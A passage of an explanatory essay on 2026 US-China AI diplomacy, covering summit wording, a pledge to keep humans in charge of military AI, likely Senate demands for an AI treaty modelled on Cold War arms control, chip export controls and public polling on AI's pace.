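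Even so, the two governments described the September agreement in slightly different words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk but could matter a great deal in a treaty, because MIRI's draft treaty would ban superintelligence and Trump's term covers every chatbot.

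The broader language of the summits is ambiguous too. Both governments said in May that they would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", while Wang said the phrase meant mostly cooperation, with competition kept within limits. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". Nixon and Brezhnev also found ambiguity useful in 1972, when they signed unequal submarine limits while their negotiators disagreed about the reason for the inequality, but those limits were numerical, unlike the summit language.

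The Shenzhen understanding may be the most important of the three results. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire wrote in May that this agreement was probably "a class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Six months later, Trump and Xi appeared to extend the principle to all major military action.

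He may still be right. Having a human involved is a much weaker condition than doing without AI, since an officer could approve a machine-written plan in seconds. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the rule would work. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

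### What would the Senate ask for?

Any equal cap on AI would satisfy Senator Henry Jackson's 1972 request that future treaties not hold the United States to lower limits than its rival. That request was hard to meet when Moscow had more launchers. The United States now has far more compute than China, so accepting equality would mean giving up some of that advantage.

Senators would therefore be more likely to ask, as Nitze and Jack Kemp did of earlier treaties, whether the agreement left the United States more secure. Many of them would probably take that to mean keeping the lead. Most of the pressure in Washington during 2026 was to keep it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country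 that could copy it and leapfrog the United States. In July Anthropic urged tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by distilling American models, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

If Goldstein and Salib are right about China, demanding superiority in the text of an agreement would end the negotiation. Senators could get a similar result more discreetly by accepting an equal ceiling and insisting on stricter chip controls in return for their votes. The Senate has won concessions for its consent before, as when Obama promised money for the nuclear complex to get New START approved. This time the concession would tighten the policy that Beijing most wants removed.

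Public opinion, however, might favor a limit. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a post by the writer josefely (2026), notes that majorities in both parties said "too fast." That is promising for a president who wants a limit, but the poll did not measure whether people who dislike the pace of AI would feel differently about a treaty that let China catch up.

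The government has not settled its own policy on the controls either. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining the controls away and enforcing them much more strictly, and predicted a policy somewhere in between. Until the government decides, senators cannot know whether an equal ceiling would preserve the American lead or end it.

A president could avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by submitting a temporary agreement to both houses of Congress, as Nixon did in 1972, or by making a political promise, which needs no vote. All three of the 2026 outcomes were political promises. For now, Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle than the Senate. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation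 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
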